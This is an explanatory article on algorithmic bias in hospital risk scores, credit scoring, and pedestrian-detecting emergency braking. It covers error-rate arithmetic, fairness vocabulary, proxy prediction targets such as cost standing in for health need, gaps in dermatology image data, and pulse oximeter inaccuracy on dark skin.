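# Algorithmic bias in medical, financial and transport AI: how disparate outcomes arise and how fairness criteria conflict

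## What these systems decide and how unequal results are described

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system works worse, or decides less favourably, for some groups of people than for others. The groups may differ by race, sex, age, disability or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Bias can arise even when nobody intends it and the system has no record of anyone's group. In medicine, it can leave sick patients without extra care. In lending, it can deny loans to people who would have repaid them, and in driving, it can make a car brake late, or not at all, for certain pedestrians.

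Concern about algorithmic bias predates the current wave of AI. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) dates its emergence as a full academic subject to the late 1990s, after Friedman and Nissenbaum had classified bias in computer systems by whether it came from existing institutions, technical constraints, or the setting in which people use the system. Wider attention came in 2016, when ProPublica journalists reported that a widely used American score for predicting reoffending was biased against racial minorities. The concern is older in finance, where, according to Chhun, Fliche and Uri's *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (2026), fairness has been an issue since firms first used statistical models to grant loans and price insurance.

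Most of these systems are predictive models rather than chatbots. They estimate something unknown about a person or a scene. Chhun and his co-authors write that generative AI is spreading fast in finance, but that firms do not yet use it at scale for the decisions that raise the hardest fairness questions.

### Three kinds of system

A hospital or insurer that offers extra care, such as follow-up by a nurse, has to choose which patients to invite. A risk score ranks the patients, and staff invite those near the top. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey and reports that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those users, 87% applied it to find high-risk outpatients who needed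 intervention, according to Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025), which draws on the same government brief. Together, these figures suggest that about six in ten non-federal acute care hospitals flag outpatients this way, though not all of them will use the flag to fill places in a care programme.

Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Of the hospitals that used it, 74% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% said they had evaluated all or most. These figures are self-reported. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded, so Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to compensate.

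A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and a lender uses it to approve or refuse the loan. The European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. The uses it lists include credit scoring, fraud detection, customer support and writing meeting minutes, so the share of banks that score borrowers with AI could be much lower.

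PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a new model at the American instalment lender Affirm. The model works in real time at shop checkouts and approves some people whom the company's earlier models would have declined, including people with no FICO score, the standard American credit rating. In business lending, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now let AI score companies and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

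In cars, pedestrian automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision with a person ahead and applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. It commonly relies on a camera, sometimes with radar. In the United States, the share of new vehicles with this system rose from 1.4% in model year 2015 to 91.9% in model year 2023, according to *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the federal road safety agency. These figures cover new vehicles from nine manufacturers with about 80% of the market, not all cars on the road. In the EU, all new cars and vans have had to carry emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

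Driverless taxis depend even more on detection because they have no driver to notice a person the software misses. Waymo, the largest American operator, had expanded to 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

### From past cases to a decision

Developers build all three kinds of system in much the same way. They collect past cases whose answers they already know, and each known answer is called the target, or label. A lender has old applications, with each borrower's income, debts and payment history, and a record of who repaid. A carmaker has street images in which human annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian.

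Training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to shrink the average gap between its estimates and the recorded answers. The result is a formula, sometimes a very large one, that converts the details of a new case into an estimate, called the score. For a loan applicant, the score might be a 0.87 probability of repayment.

Training a model to minimise its average error favours the majority group and allows larger errors for everyone else. If 95% of the training cases come from one group and 5% from another, cutting the error by one percentage point in the large group improves the average as much as cutting it by 19 points in the small one. Chhun and colleagues list this effect among the ways a model can amplify inequality already present in its data.

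A score is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold, the cut-off above which the lender approves, the hospital invites or the car brakes. Training does not supply it, because it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a lender earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $2,000 on a default. For an applicant whose probability of repayment is *p*, the expected profit is

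500*p* − 2,000(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. A lender that lost just $500 on a default would put the threshold at 0.5 and approve many more people with exactly the same model. In a care programme the number of places often fixes the cut-off. In a car, engineers have to weigh a missed pedestrian against hard braking for a shadow.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default, the same make-up as in the worked example by Chhun and colleagues. The lender approves 80 of the 100, but some of its decisions are wrong.

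| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Refused | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A "positive" in this example is a borrower who repays. The base rate is the share of the group who are positives, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom the lender wrongly approves. The lender approves 8 of the 20 people who would default, so the rate is 40%. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of actual positives whom the lender wrongly refuses, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of approved people who repay. The lender approves 80 people and 72 of them repay, so the value is 90%.

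Much confusion in arguments about fairness comes from the denominators. The same 8 approved defaulters are 40% of all defaulters and 10% of all approved borrowers. The lender can truthfully report that only one approved loan in ten goes bad, while a critic truthfully replies that the lender approves four in ten of the people who will default. (The miss rate also happens to be 8 out of 80, but those 8 are different people, the good borrowers who went home without a loan.)

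The base rate helps show how much the screening achieves. If the lender approved everyone in group A, 80% of the loans would be repaid. With screening, 90% of the loans it makes to the group are repaid, but it turns away 8 people who would have repaid theirs.

An auditor calculates these figures separately for each group and compares them. Two groups can match on one measure and differ widely on another. When their base rates differ, the main fairness criteria cannot all hold at once.

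A real lender could not complete the table. It learns what happened to the 80 loans it made, but not which of the 20 refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The lender can still calculate the positive predictive value, which needs only the approved row. Both error rates also need the refused row, which the lender has to estimate. Chhun and colleagues say the available methods have had mixed success, so the reliability of a lender's miss rate depends on how the lender estimated it.

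A "positive" is the case a system is designed to find. A positive result is good news for a borrower but bad news for a patient taking a diagnostic test, where it indicates disease. The most harmful type of error therefore differs between systems.

| System | Positive | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Borrower who repays | Loan goes to someone who defaults | Good borrower gets no loan |
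| Diagnostic test | Patient with the disease | Healthy patient faces needless follow-up | Sick patient goes untreated |
| Care-programme score | Patient who needs extra care | Place goes to someone who needs it less | Patient in need gets no offer |
| Pedestrian detector | Person in the car's path | Car brakes for nothing | Car fails to brake for a person |

In the medical and driving rows, the false negative is usually the more serious error, although a car that brakes hard without cause can be hit from behind. Lending is less clear-cut, because a wrongly refused applicant loses a home or a business opportunity, while a wrongly approved one ends up with a debt they cannot pay. European law addresses both errors. According to Chhun and colleagues, the older customer-protection rules aim mainly to prevent loans that should not be made, while the EU's AI Act focuses more on preventing exclusion.

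Emergency braking systems still miss pedestrians often enough to matter. In night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, they avoided none of the impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Some of the remaining 40% may be cases of late braking rather than failed detection. When AAA dressed its test pedestrians in the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so a system's average miss rate can be a poor guide to the risk for a particular person on a particular road.

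### Disparity, bias and discrimination

When an audit finds a gap between two groups, people are quick to call it "bias" or "discrimination", and often use the words interchangeably. Chhun and colleagues, who work at the French financial supervisor ACPR, distinguish three terms in a discussion paper. The paper does not commit the ACPR, but its vocabulary is precise enough to use.

A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in what a model produces or how well it performs. The term describes a measurement and does not imply fault. For example, any lending model that uses income will give different scores to groups with different incomes.

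A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard. The standard is often accuracy, but it can also be quality of service or robustness, meaning that the model should be no more fragile for one population than for another. Anyone who alleges bias has to say which standard they mean and why it suits the case.

Discrimination is a bias that someone judges unacceptable, given the context, the harm, the rights at stake and the law. A supervisor applies legal standards, while a bank may set stricter standards for itself.

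The lender from the table can illustrate all three. Suppose it also has 100 applicants from a group B, of whom 50 would repay, and it approves 50 of them. Its approval rates are 80% for A and 50% for B, a disparity of 30 points. Since the groups also differ by 30 points in how many would repay, the gap alone does not show whether the lender is doing anything wrong. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 people it approves in B repay and 10 default. The lender has then refused 10 of the 50 people in B who would have repaid, a miss rate of 20%, against 10% in A. This is a bias if the standard is that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan. Whether it is discrimination depends on facts beyond these figures, such as whether the lender has an objective reason for the practice that produces the gap and how much harm the refusals do.

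Most of the real disagreement is about which standard to use. Chhun and colleagues mention two that researchers traditionally contrast, the world as it is and the world as it should be. For example, group B might default more often partly because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest. A model that predicts those defaults correctly is unbiased if the standard is accuracy, but biased if the standard is how people would have repaid on equal terms.

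Birhane uses "algorithmic bias" more broadly, to cover prejudicial, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate results. She reports that critics of the term argue that "bias" makes harm sound like a technical accident, which takes responsibility away from the people who build and deploy these systems. They also argue that fairness metrics leave out questions of power, including whether a given system ought to exist. The three-part vocabulary addresses part of this criticism, because a finding of discrimination requires an explicit judgement about harm and rights, but it does not help decide whether to build the system.

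### Where inequality enters

Finding a gap between groups in an audit does not identify its source, and there are five possible sources. The target may be a poor proxy for what the organisation cares about, as when a programme for sick patients selects people by their predicted cost. The data may include too few members of a group, describe them less accurately or preserve the results of past discrimination. Inputs such as postcode or type of phone can indicate a person's ethnic origin even when the model has no field for it. A single threshold applied to everyone can still exclude far more of one group than of another. Finally, a system may be used on people unlike those in its training data, and its decisions also shape the data for the next version. For example, if a lender keeps refusing a group, that group builds up no record of repayment.

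## Choosing what the system predicts

Developers choose a system's prediction target before training it, and that choice can make the system unfair even if its predictions are equally accurate for every group. Hospitals and lenders rarely have data that directly measure what they care about. Hospitals, for example, don't record a patient's need for extra care as a variable, but they do have bills, so developers often predict spending instead.

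Suppose patients in group A receive $2,000 of care a year for each chronic illness, and patients in group B receive $1,500 because they find it harder to get to a doctor. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the same score, $12,000, to a patient in A with six illnesses and a patient in B with eight. If $12,000 is the cut-off for a care programme, patients in B have to be sicker than patients in A to qualify. More data would not help, because the spending predictions are already correct.

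### Cost as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found this pattern in a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for care programmes. Their data covered 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

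The tool passed the obvious check for bias, since patients with the same score had roughly the same later spending whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of long-run blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points, which was associated with a 30% difference in mortality in earlier clinical research.

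Both findings can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference is $1,801 a year with the number of chronic conditions held constant, and $1,144 with the specific illnesses held constant. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other explanations: poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. The hospital's data cannot show how much each cause contributes.

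To measure how the gap affected places in the programme, the team simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Some retellings misreport these figures as the percentage of Black patients who get help. The simulation uses data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% is a better guide to the size of the gap than to what a repaired tool would achieve.

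Training new models gives a more realistic answer. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three, each to predict a different target and all without race as an input, and tested them on patients excluded from training. The table covers patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
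|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what its developers trained it to find, but the differences are modest. The racial make-up of the top group changes far more, and nearly doubles from the first row to the last. (The 14.1% is not comparable with the earlier 17.7%, which comes from the commercial tool.)

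Cost was a reasonable thing to try predicting. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently and that the data need no cleaning. But the evidence is that care programmes prevent emergencies without lowering overall spending, which weakens the case for predicting total cost even for an insurer that wants to save money.

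Health measures are also imperfect targets. A hospital wants to give its places to the patients who will benefit most, and those may not be the sickest. Counting a patient's chronic conditions gives a better estimate of that benefit than adding up their bills, but it doesn't measure the benefit directly.

The team then contacted the tool's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

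### What happened to the tool, and to cost as a target

The paper did not name the tool, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro when they opened an investigation in October 2019, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The regulators told the company to stop using the tool or produce evidence against the study, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying it had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", which nobody disputed, and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient was supposed to matter most.

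The hospital's records give some idea of how much the doctors helped. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%.

In a 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said that the people he dealt with at the tool's maker were motivated to fix the problem. He said the company itself estimated that the tool screened 70 million Americans a year. His team had since worked with several other insurers, he said, and every cost-predicting tool they examined was biased. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) reported that many of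 the biased algorithms were still in use and that developers often sold cost predictors as predictors of "health needs".

In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older people, the government also pays insurers by formulas based on past spending. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that these formulas often pay less for Black and Hispanic members than their care requires. Some researchers still use the weak check for bias, which Impact Pro would have passed. In *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, researchers who built a cost model for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, looked for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs in each racial group.

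A developer who is stuck with a cost target can at least reconsider the inputs. The usual advice is to include everything, since useless inputs do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this fails when the target is a proxy. Let *D* be the amount by which an extra input changes an ideally trained model's estimate for a person, and *Y* the outcome that really matters. Among people who look alike on the other inputs, *D* averages zero, so the extra input changes the mean squared error in predicting *Y* by

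E[*D*²] − 2E[*DY*].

The first term is never negative. If the adjustment is unrelated to the true outcome, or tends to move in the opposite direction, the error grows, even though the same input improves the prediction of the proxy.

Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors compared two models that predicted cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only 128 inputs describing current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. This may partly explain why Milliman, an actuarial firm, found no sign of racial bias when it tested two of its own Medicare risk models, which are based on diagnoses. Milliman sells those models, so an outside test would carry more weight.

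### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

A doctor's judgement can be a poor target too. Black patients report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The cause might lie outside the knee, in stress for example, or the radiologists' grading scale might not capture something inside it. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that the usual scale comes from studies of White male coal miners in England in the 1940s and 1950s.

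He and his colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict each patient's own pain score instead of the more obvious target, the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose images were not used in training. Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain than other patients on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Among patients with the same model score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model explained 43%.

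The model used only the image, so whatever it detected must be visible there. It predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it is unlikely to have relied only on signs of a patient's race rather than signs of disease. The researchers could not say which features of the knee it used. More than half of the gap remains, and UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen Comment on a Study* points to psychological and social causes that X-rays cannot show, including stress from racism.

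For a treatment meant to relieve pain, the patient's report is closer than the grade to what matters. Researchers presumably preferred the grade because pain scores are subjective. The choice between them could affect who gets surgery. If doctors required severe pain and a severe model score, instead of severe pain and a severe grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11% to 22%.

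### Default, late payment or profit

Lenders have the same problem. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) that financial data contain no variable called "creditworthiness". A lender can predict default, late payment or profit, and each choice favours different people.

Suppose two groups each have 100 borrowers, of whom 90 repay in full and 10 default. In group A, 5 of the 90 who repay are late with an instalment at some point. In group B, 20 are late, perhaps because their wages arrive irregularly. If the target is "ever late or in default", the rate is 15% in group A and 30% in group B. An accurate model will then rate group B as twice as risky, although both groups default equally often. Late payments cost a lender money through reminders and delay, but far less than a lost loan.

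Default is closer to the loss a lender wants to avoid, but a group's default rate can still reflect the higher interest that earlier lenders charged it. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) note that credit scores predict outcomes related to income and so carry over inequalities in jobs and pay.

When two borrowers are equally likely to default, the one who pays a higher interest rate is more profitable to the lender. A model trained to predict profit will therefore tend to favour people whom the lender can overcharge. It could even raise approvals in a disadvantaged group, and an audit of approval rates would then show an improvement although the group's members were paying too much for their loans.

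### When some misses matter more

The *Playbook* gives a medical example similar to driving. Nearly every US emergency department uses the Emergency Severity Index to decide which patients a medical team should assess first. The index combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of the resources a patient will use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. A quick assessment takes little time, while leaving a critical patient in the waiting room can be fatal, so misses matter much more than false alarms. Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then measured how well the index caught them. It did much better for White patients than for Black patients.

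Developers of pedestrian detectors face a similar choice, because they need an overall score to decide which version to keep. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pedestrians, 950 on the pavement and 50 in the car's path. Detector X misses 40 on the pavement and 10 in the path. Detector Y misses 60 on the pavement and 1 in the path. An average score that weighs all misses equally ranks X higher, with 50 misses against 61, although X is ten times as likely to miss someone in the car's path. If children run out between parked cars more often than adults do, a developer who picks X also picks the detector that is more dangerous for children, without comparing results by age. A better score would weigh each miss by the chance that the car then fails to stop in time.

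### Testing the target

Ordinary accuracy checks cannot reveal a bad target, because they compare the predictions with that target. The test in the *Playbook* uses a separate measure.

1. Ask which decision the score informs, and name the quantity that ought to drive it. For a care programme that is future health need.
2. Find out which variable the model actually predicts. A label such as "risk" does not settle this, and the staff who use the score may not know.
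3. Find a second measure of the quantity from step 1, and preferably several with different weaknesses.
4. Sort people into narrow bands by score, and compare the groups' averages on the second measure within each band.

If *R* is the score and *H* the second measure, a sound target should give

E[*H* | *R* = *r*, group A] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, group B]

at every score *r*, and above all near the cut-off. If B's average need is higher at the same score, people in B have to be worse off to get the same help. With a loan the reading is similar. If B's members repay more often at the same score, the lender is holding them to a higher standard. The bands have to be narrow because in a wide one, such as everyone above the cut-off, one group may cluster near the top, and its average will differ for that reason alone.

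When the test finds a gap, Obermeyer and colleagues first try retraining on the second measure. Repeating the comparison with that measure is then an easier test, because the new model was trained to predict it. It helps to have kept a third measure, such as blood pressure, for this check. Developers may not need to train a full model for every candidate target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, that compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

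This depends on the second measure being better than the target, which it sometimes isn't. Chronic conditions enter the record only when a patient sees a doctor who diagnoses them. If Black patients get fewer diagnoses for the same illness, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the real difference, though the direction of the error is at least known. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some measurement bias as inevitable, and two measures that share the same bias can agree while both are wrong.

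In other cases the measure exists only for some people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as *Y* = *ZY*\*, where *Y*\* is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 if someone observed it and 0 otherwise. A developer who treats every recorded zero as a true zero will count an untested diabetic as healthy. One organisation that worked with Obermeyer's team wanted to find patients with high blood sugar, but some of its patients had never been tested. It trained a model only on those who had, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. A lender has no comparable test for the applicants it refuses, because it can find out whether they would repay only by lending to them.

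Some outcomes are impractical to observe. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only who gets arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrest cases and simulated the crimes missing from those records under a range of assumptions about how reoffending relates to neighbourhood. Leaving neighbourhood out of the model improved its predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others, and arrest data cannot show which assumption is right. A developer can report how the answer changes with the assumption, but has no second measure for comparing people from different groups who have the same score. If no repair works well enough, the *Playbook*'s last resort is to stop using the system.

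## Checking who is in the data and how well they are measured

A model with a well-chosen target can still fail a group because of the records it learns from. The group may make up too little of the data to influence the model, its members' details may be less accurate, or their outcomes may be missing. An auditor has to check for each fault separately because the remedies differ. For example, collecting more records does not help if they all contain the same error.

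### One rule for two groups

Suppose a blood marker runs from 0 to 100, and people's values spread evenly over that range. In group A, everyone above 60 has a certain disease. In group B, everyone above 40 has it. A developer trains a model on 900 people from A and 100 from B, and the model can use only one cut-off, *t*, for everybody. With a cut-off between 40 and 60, it wrongly flags 9(60 − *t*) healthy people in A and misses *t* − 40 sick people in B. The total number of errors is

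9(60 − *t*) + (*t* − 40) = 500 − 8*t*,

which is smallest at *t* = 60. The model then makes 20 errors in 1,000, so its accuracy is 98%. All 20 are sick people in B, a third of the 60 sick people in that group. Training has not struck a compromise between the groups. It has adopted A's rule outright.

Recruiting 800 more people from B would not remove the errors. With 900 people from each group, there are 180 errors in total wherever the cut-off falls, and moving it only shifts errors from one group to the other. The model needs an input that lets it apply a different cut-off to B. With that input, it needs only enough people from B to locate the right cut-off for them. Ten people spaced evenly along the scale would leave that cut-off uncertain by about 10 points, and 100 people would leave it uncertain by about one.

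An auditor can test for this fault by training a separate model for the smaller group or by giving its cases more weight. If the group's errors fall, the shared model was at fault; otherwise, the problem is probably in the group's data.

### What the skin-image archives leave out

Models that diagnose skin disease learn from photographs, and most of the publicly available photographs show pale skin. For *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) pooled 1,135,082 images from 29 public collections. They estimated that 5.8% of the images show the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by its reaction to sunlight, compared with 43.8% in their baseline for dermatology visits worldwide. Children appear in 3.0% of the images, against 31.2% in the baseline. Few images came with a recorded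 skin type, so the team used a model to estimate nearly all the skin types. On 150 test cases, five dermatologists agreed with that model more than they agreed with one another.

Models that diagnose skin lesions tend to perform worse on darker skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies that reported results by skin type. The AUC was 0.89 for the three lighter types and 0.82 for the three darker ones. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

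In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou et al. (2021) built a test set of varied skin tones with diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed. On these images, the AUC of leading models was 29–40% lower than in their original results. Training methods meant to make models robust did not correct the problem without more varied data. Fine-tuning on such data narrowed the gap, according to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*.

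That test set also contained many uncommon diseases, so skin tone may not explain the whole drop. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They measured the balanced accuracy (the share correct in each category, averaged across categories) of a model trained on skin-cancer images. The model scored 0.62 on the kinds of lesion it was trained on and 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and infections. On the test set from Daneshjou and colleagues, where the range of diagnoses is similar across skin tones, its scores for the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.14, and it did worst on the lightest skin.

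The first result is more convincing than the second. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, so the best and worst groups will differ noticeably by chance alone, and Kunwor and colleagues call this analysis underpowered. The skin-tone test also used an easier task, classifying images as benign or malignant, so the two differences are not on the same scale.

The two explanations also overlap. Gröger and colleagues found that public archives keep adding new diseases on fair skin, while the range of diseases shown on the darkest skin has stayed close to zero. A patient with dark skin and eczema is therefore poorly represented in the training data on both counts. Counting images by skin type alone will miss this, so auditors should count each diagnosis within each skin type. Similarly, a pedestrian image set can appear to have enough images of children and enough night scenes but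 include few images of children at night.

A model may be less accurate for one group even when each group contributes the same number of training images. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on lighter skin and another on darker skin, using an equal number of images. The model for darker skin was worse at telling melanoma from another skin cancer. The evidence is weak because each set had only about 150 images, but it fits the possibility that some signs of disease are harder to photograph on dark skin.

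Results for newer general-purpose models are mixed. According to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, GPT-4o detected melanoma less accurately on darker skin in a test with 324 images. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, tested its successor, GPT-5.2, on 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups, and found no systematic decline in performance on darker skin. But from magnified images, the model correctly classified only 56% of lesions as benign or malignant, when guessing would get about half right. It caught 79% of the malignant lesions in the darkest group and 48% in the lightest. Results from such an inaccurate model are weak evidence of how a useful one would perform on the same patients.

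### Patterns the model learns last

A model can also neglect a small group because its developer stops training too soon. Chhun and colleagues warn financial firms about this, citing *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025). The total error is *L* = *L*₁ + *L*₀, where *L*₁ comes from the majority and *L*₀ from the minority. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces *L* fastest. When the minority is small, *L*₁ largely determines that direction, and Bachoc and colleagues proved that under certain conditions almost any step that lowers *L* also lowers *L*₁. As the model approaches the point where *L*₁ is lowest, the influence of *L*₁ fades to nothing and only the weak influence of *L*₀ remains. Progress for the minority is then slow, and a developer who watches the total error sees it hardly move and may stop training.

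Their experiments show how long the delay can be. They removed 99% of the images from one category in a standard ten-category image set. A common image model then got almost none of that category right during its first 60 or so passes through the data. In a test on census records, high-income women made up 3% of the training set, and accuracy for them took about five times as much training to reach 90% as overall accuracy did. The delay was shorter for larger models but didn't disappear. These figures mostly measure how fast a model fits its training data, so they don't show that longer training would close the gap on new cases.

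Longer training can even add bias. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) followed a language model as it learned to link occupations with gender. The model grew more confident in predicting "male" as training went on. Stopping early lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7% and improved their fairness measure by 92.5%. This model was learning a stereotype from its text, whereas Bachoc and colleagues studied patterns that a model needs to classify the minority correctly. Since the best stopping point can be earlier or later, developers need to plot each group's errors throughout training before they choose one.

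### Oxygen readings that run too high

More training cannot fix an input that is wrong for one group. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and some devices read too high on dark skin. Bickler and colleagues reported this in healthy volunteers in 2005, but the problem drew wider concern during the COVID-19 pandemic.

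In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood, which are more reliable. Their study covered about 10,000 patients, according to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*. Occult hypoxaemia, in which true oxygen saturation is below 88% although the oximeter shows a reassuring 92% to 96%, was nearly three times as frequent in Black patients as in White patients.

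Most later studies also found a gap, though its size varies. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* covers studies in which undetected low oxygen was two or three times as common in Black patients as in White patients, and one of infants in which the rates were 9.2% for Black infants and 7.7% for White infants. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates were 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children. The extent of the resulting harm is less certain. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found that patients with undetected low oxygen fare worse, but found only suggestive evidence that the consequences differ by race.

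*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, argues that nearly all recent hospital studies pooled several makes and so cannot show which devices are at fault. A hospital therefore needs to check its own devices. For a developer who trains on records from many hospitals, the pooled figure is the relevant one, because the records will contain readings from the same mixture of devices.

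The error reaches a model in two ways, the first of which is through its inputs. In a study of COVID-19 patients whose true saturation was 85–89%, Crooks and colleagues found that oximeters read too high by an average of 2.4 percentage points in White patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 5.8 in Asian patients. With those average errors, a White, a Black and an Asian patient who all have a true saturation of 87% would show readings of 89.4%, 90.9% and 92.8%. A warning system that alerts below 90% would flag only the White patient. A model that learns its own cut-off from mostly White patients will make a similar mistake, because it learns what a reading of 91% usually means for White patients.

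The second way is through the target. If a developer defines low oxygen as an oximeter reading below 90%, the records will label the other two patients as healthy. The model will learn to reproduce those labels, and only a separate measure, in this case the arterial test, can reveal the problem.

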